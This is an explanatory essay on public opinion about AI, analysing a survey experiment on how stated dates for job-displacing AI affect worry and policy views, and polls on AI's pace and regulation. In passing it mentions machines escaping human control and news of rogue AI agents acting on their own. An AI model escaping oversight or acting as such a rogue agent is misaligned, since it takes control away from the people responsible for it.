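More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than AI that could do all jobs. Some may think a superintelligence would still be bad at certain jobs, such as plumbing. They may also have based their answers on how familiar each story was, and machines that escape human control are a much more familiar story than machines that can do every job.

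### An experiment with three dates

Advocates of stricter rules for AI often assume that people would demand action if they knew how soon it was coming. Zhang and another political scientist, Anil Menon, tested this in March 2024 on 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their paper, and UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the procedure:

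1. Menon and Zhang randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.
2. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The texts said that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, in 2030 or in 2060.
3. The fourth group, the control, received no information about timing.
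4. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone.

A nearer date generally made no difference. People who read that the change would come in 2026 were not significantly more worried than those who read 2060, and did not want significantly more government action. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a date and found them modestly more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but no different in their views on policy. The combined group expected automation slightly sooner, but the dates they gave for job losses did not change much.

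When each group was compared separately with the control group, only the one that read 2060 was significantly more worried about losing their jobs. UC Merced also writes that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result and with the paper's abstract.

The result for 2060 may be partly luck. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, so a difference of up to about six percentage points between two of them could easily arise by chance. Even if all three texts made people slightly more worried by the same amount, the increase might be statistically significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in the other two. So the experiment doesn't establish that a distant date worries people more than a near one.

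### Why the near dates had so little effect

Menon and Zhang suggest that people found a forecast of 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible, because in March 2024 a nurse who had tried ChatGPT had good reason to doubt that it would take her job by the end of 2026, less than three years away. She was right, as there had been no mass unemployment by the autumn of 2026. But Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible people found the forecasts, so their explanation remains a guess.

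The AIMS results are compatible with people finding 2026 absurd, even though the median American in 2023 already expected AGI within two years. Someone can expect AGI to exist in 2026 and still expect hospitals to employ nurses for decades afterwards.

Reading the date 2060 seems to have made people more worried. This is some evidence against the explanation that people already thought AI was coming soon and so learned nothing new from the near dates. If they had already expected it soon, 2060 should have reassured them.

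The simplest explanation is that reading about job losses makes people think about them, whatever date the text gives. This would explain why the three groups together were more worried than the control group but differed so little from one another. It would also explain the lack of any effect on policy views. If a text made an extra 6 percent of readers worried, and a third of those came to support a basic income as a result, support would rise by two percentage points, far too little to detect in groups of 610.

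The date made little difference in Menon and Zhang's study even though they chose a subject that people care about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of different messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them and the risk of human extinction had the least.

Menon and Zhang conclude that "Americans' beliefs about automation risks are stubborn". Their evidence supports this only for how people respond to a single short text in a survey. Years of news coverage, or seeing a colleague lose her job to a machine, might have a much larger effect.

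### A date is not a speed

Menon and Zhang varied when the change would come, but not how long it would take, so their experiment can't show whether describing AGI as a single event worries people more than describing it as a gradual process. A sudden arrival might worry people more because it sounds more dramatic, or a gradual one might because it seems more believable and its first effects come sooner.

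No published experiment appears to have tested this. The closest are three online experiments that political scientists at the University of Zurich conducted with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about harms it already causes. Catastrophes tend to be sudden and present harms tend to be ongoing, but the two also differ in severity, likelihood and familiarity, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of suddenness.

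Such an experiment would be hard to design because a gradual process has no single date. One group could read that AI will suddenly become able to do nearly all jobs in 2035, and another that AI will take over one occupation after another. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to match the timing of the two versions. If the gradual process ended in 2035, the first job losses would come years earlier than in the sudden version, and if it began in 2035, most would come later. Running it from 2025 to 2045 would give it the same midpoint, but readers might care more about when it starts. The researchers would probably need several gradual versions to separate the effect of speed from the effect of timing.

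There is also little evidence about the influence of films and headlines. The Sentience Institute lists science fiction and the mass media among the causes of public concern, but does not measure how much they contribute. The institute is now studying the effects of stories about AI, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026).

### Concern about speed

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

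In 2023, 49 percent of AIMS respondents said that AI development was too fast, but most of the apparent increase since then could come from differences in how the pollsters handled undecided people. In the AIMS survey, 19 percent were uncertain, whereas the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 percent. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 60 percent in 2023 and 65 percent in 2026.

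More people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from earlier that month, also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

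Support for such measures depends on how the question is worded. In the AIMS survey, 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development, which leaves at most 29 percent opposed. But when asked whether they opposed it, 37 percent said they did. Some people evidently agree with whatever a pollster proposes. A majority favored slowing down under either wording, but its size is uncertain.

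Thinking that AI is developing too fast is different from expecting AGI to arrive all at once. A teacher who doesn't believe in AGI may still complain that AI is changing homework faster than her school can write rules for it, and an engineer who expects an intelligence explosion in 2030 may think the present pace is about right. The polls' headline results cover opinions on speed, danger and regulation, but not what share of Americans think that AGI already exists or that it will come suddenly.

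In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. But steady exponential progress would surprise anyone who expected slower progress, so this result is stronger evidence of what respondents had expected than of whether progress has been sudden or gradual.

Quinnipiac's September poll also allows a rough before-and-after comparison around OpenAI's and Nvidia's talk of AGI that month. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is one of the answers we would expect to change if people had taken the declarations to mean that their lives were about to be transformed. Other concerns did grow, as YouGov reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September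 18 to 21. But September also brought news of rogue AI agents and a public debate about slowing AI down, so we can't attribute that rise to the word "AGI".

Much of the public's fear doesn't depend on AGI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. A machine that can drive a truck doesn't have to be able to do anything else, and trucking companies could replace their drivers over many years.

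People can also worry about AI without expecting AGI soon. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the public expected AI to progress more slowly and matter less by 2040 than the experts did. Yet only 42 percent of the public thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts and 69.8 percent of the superforecasters.
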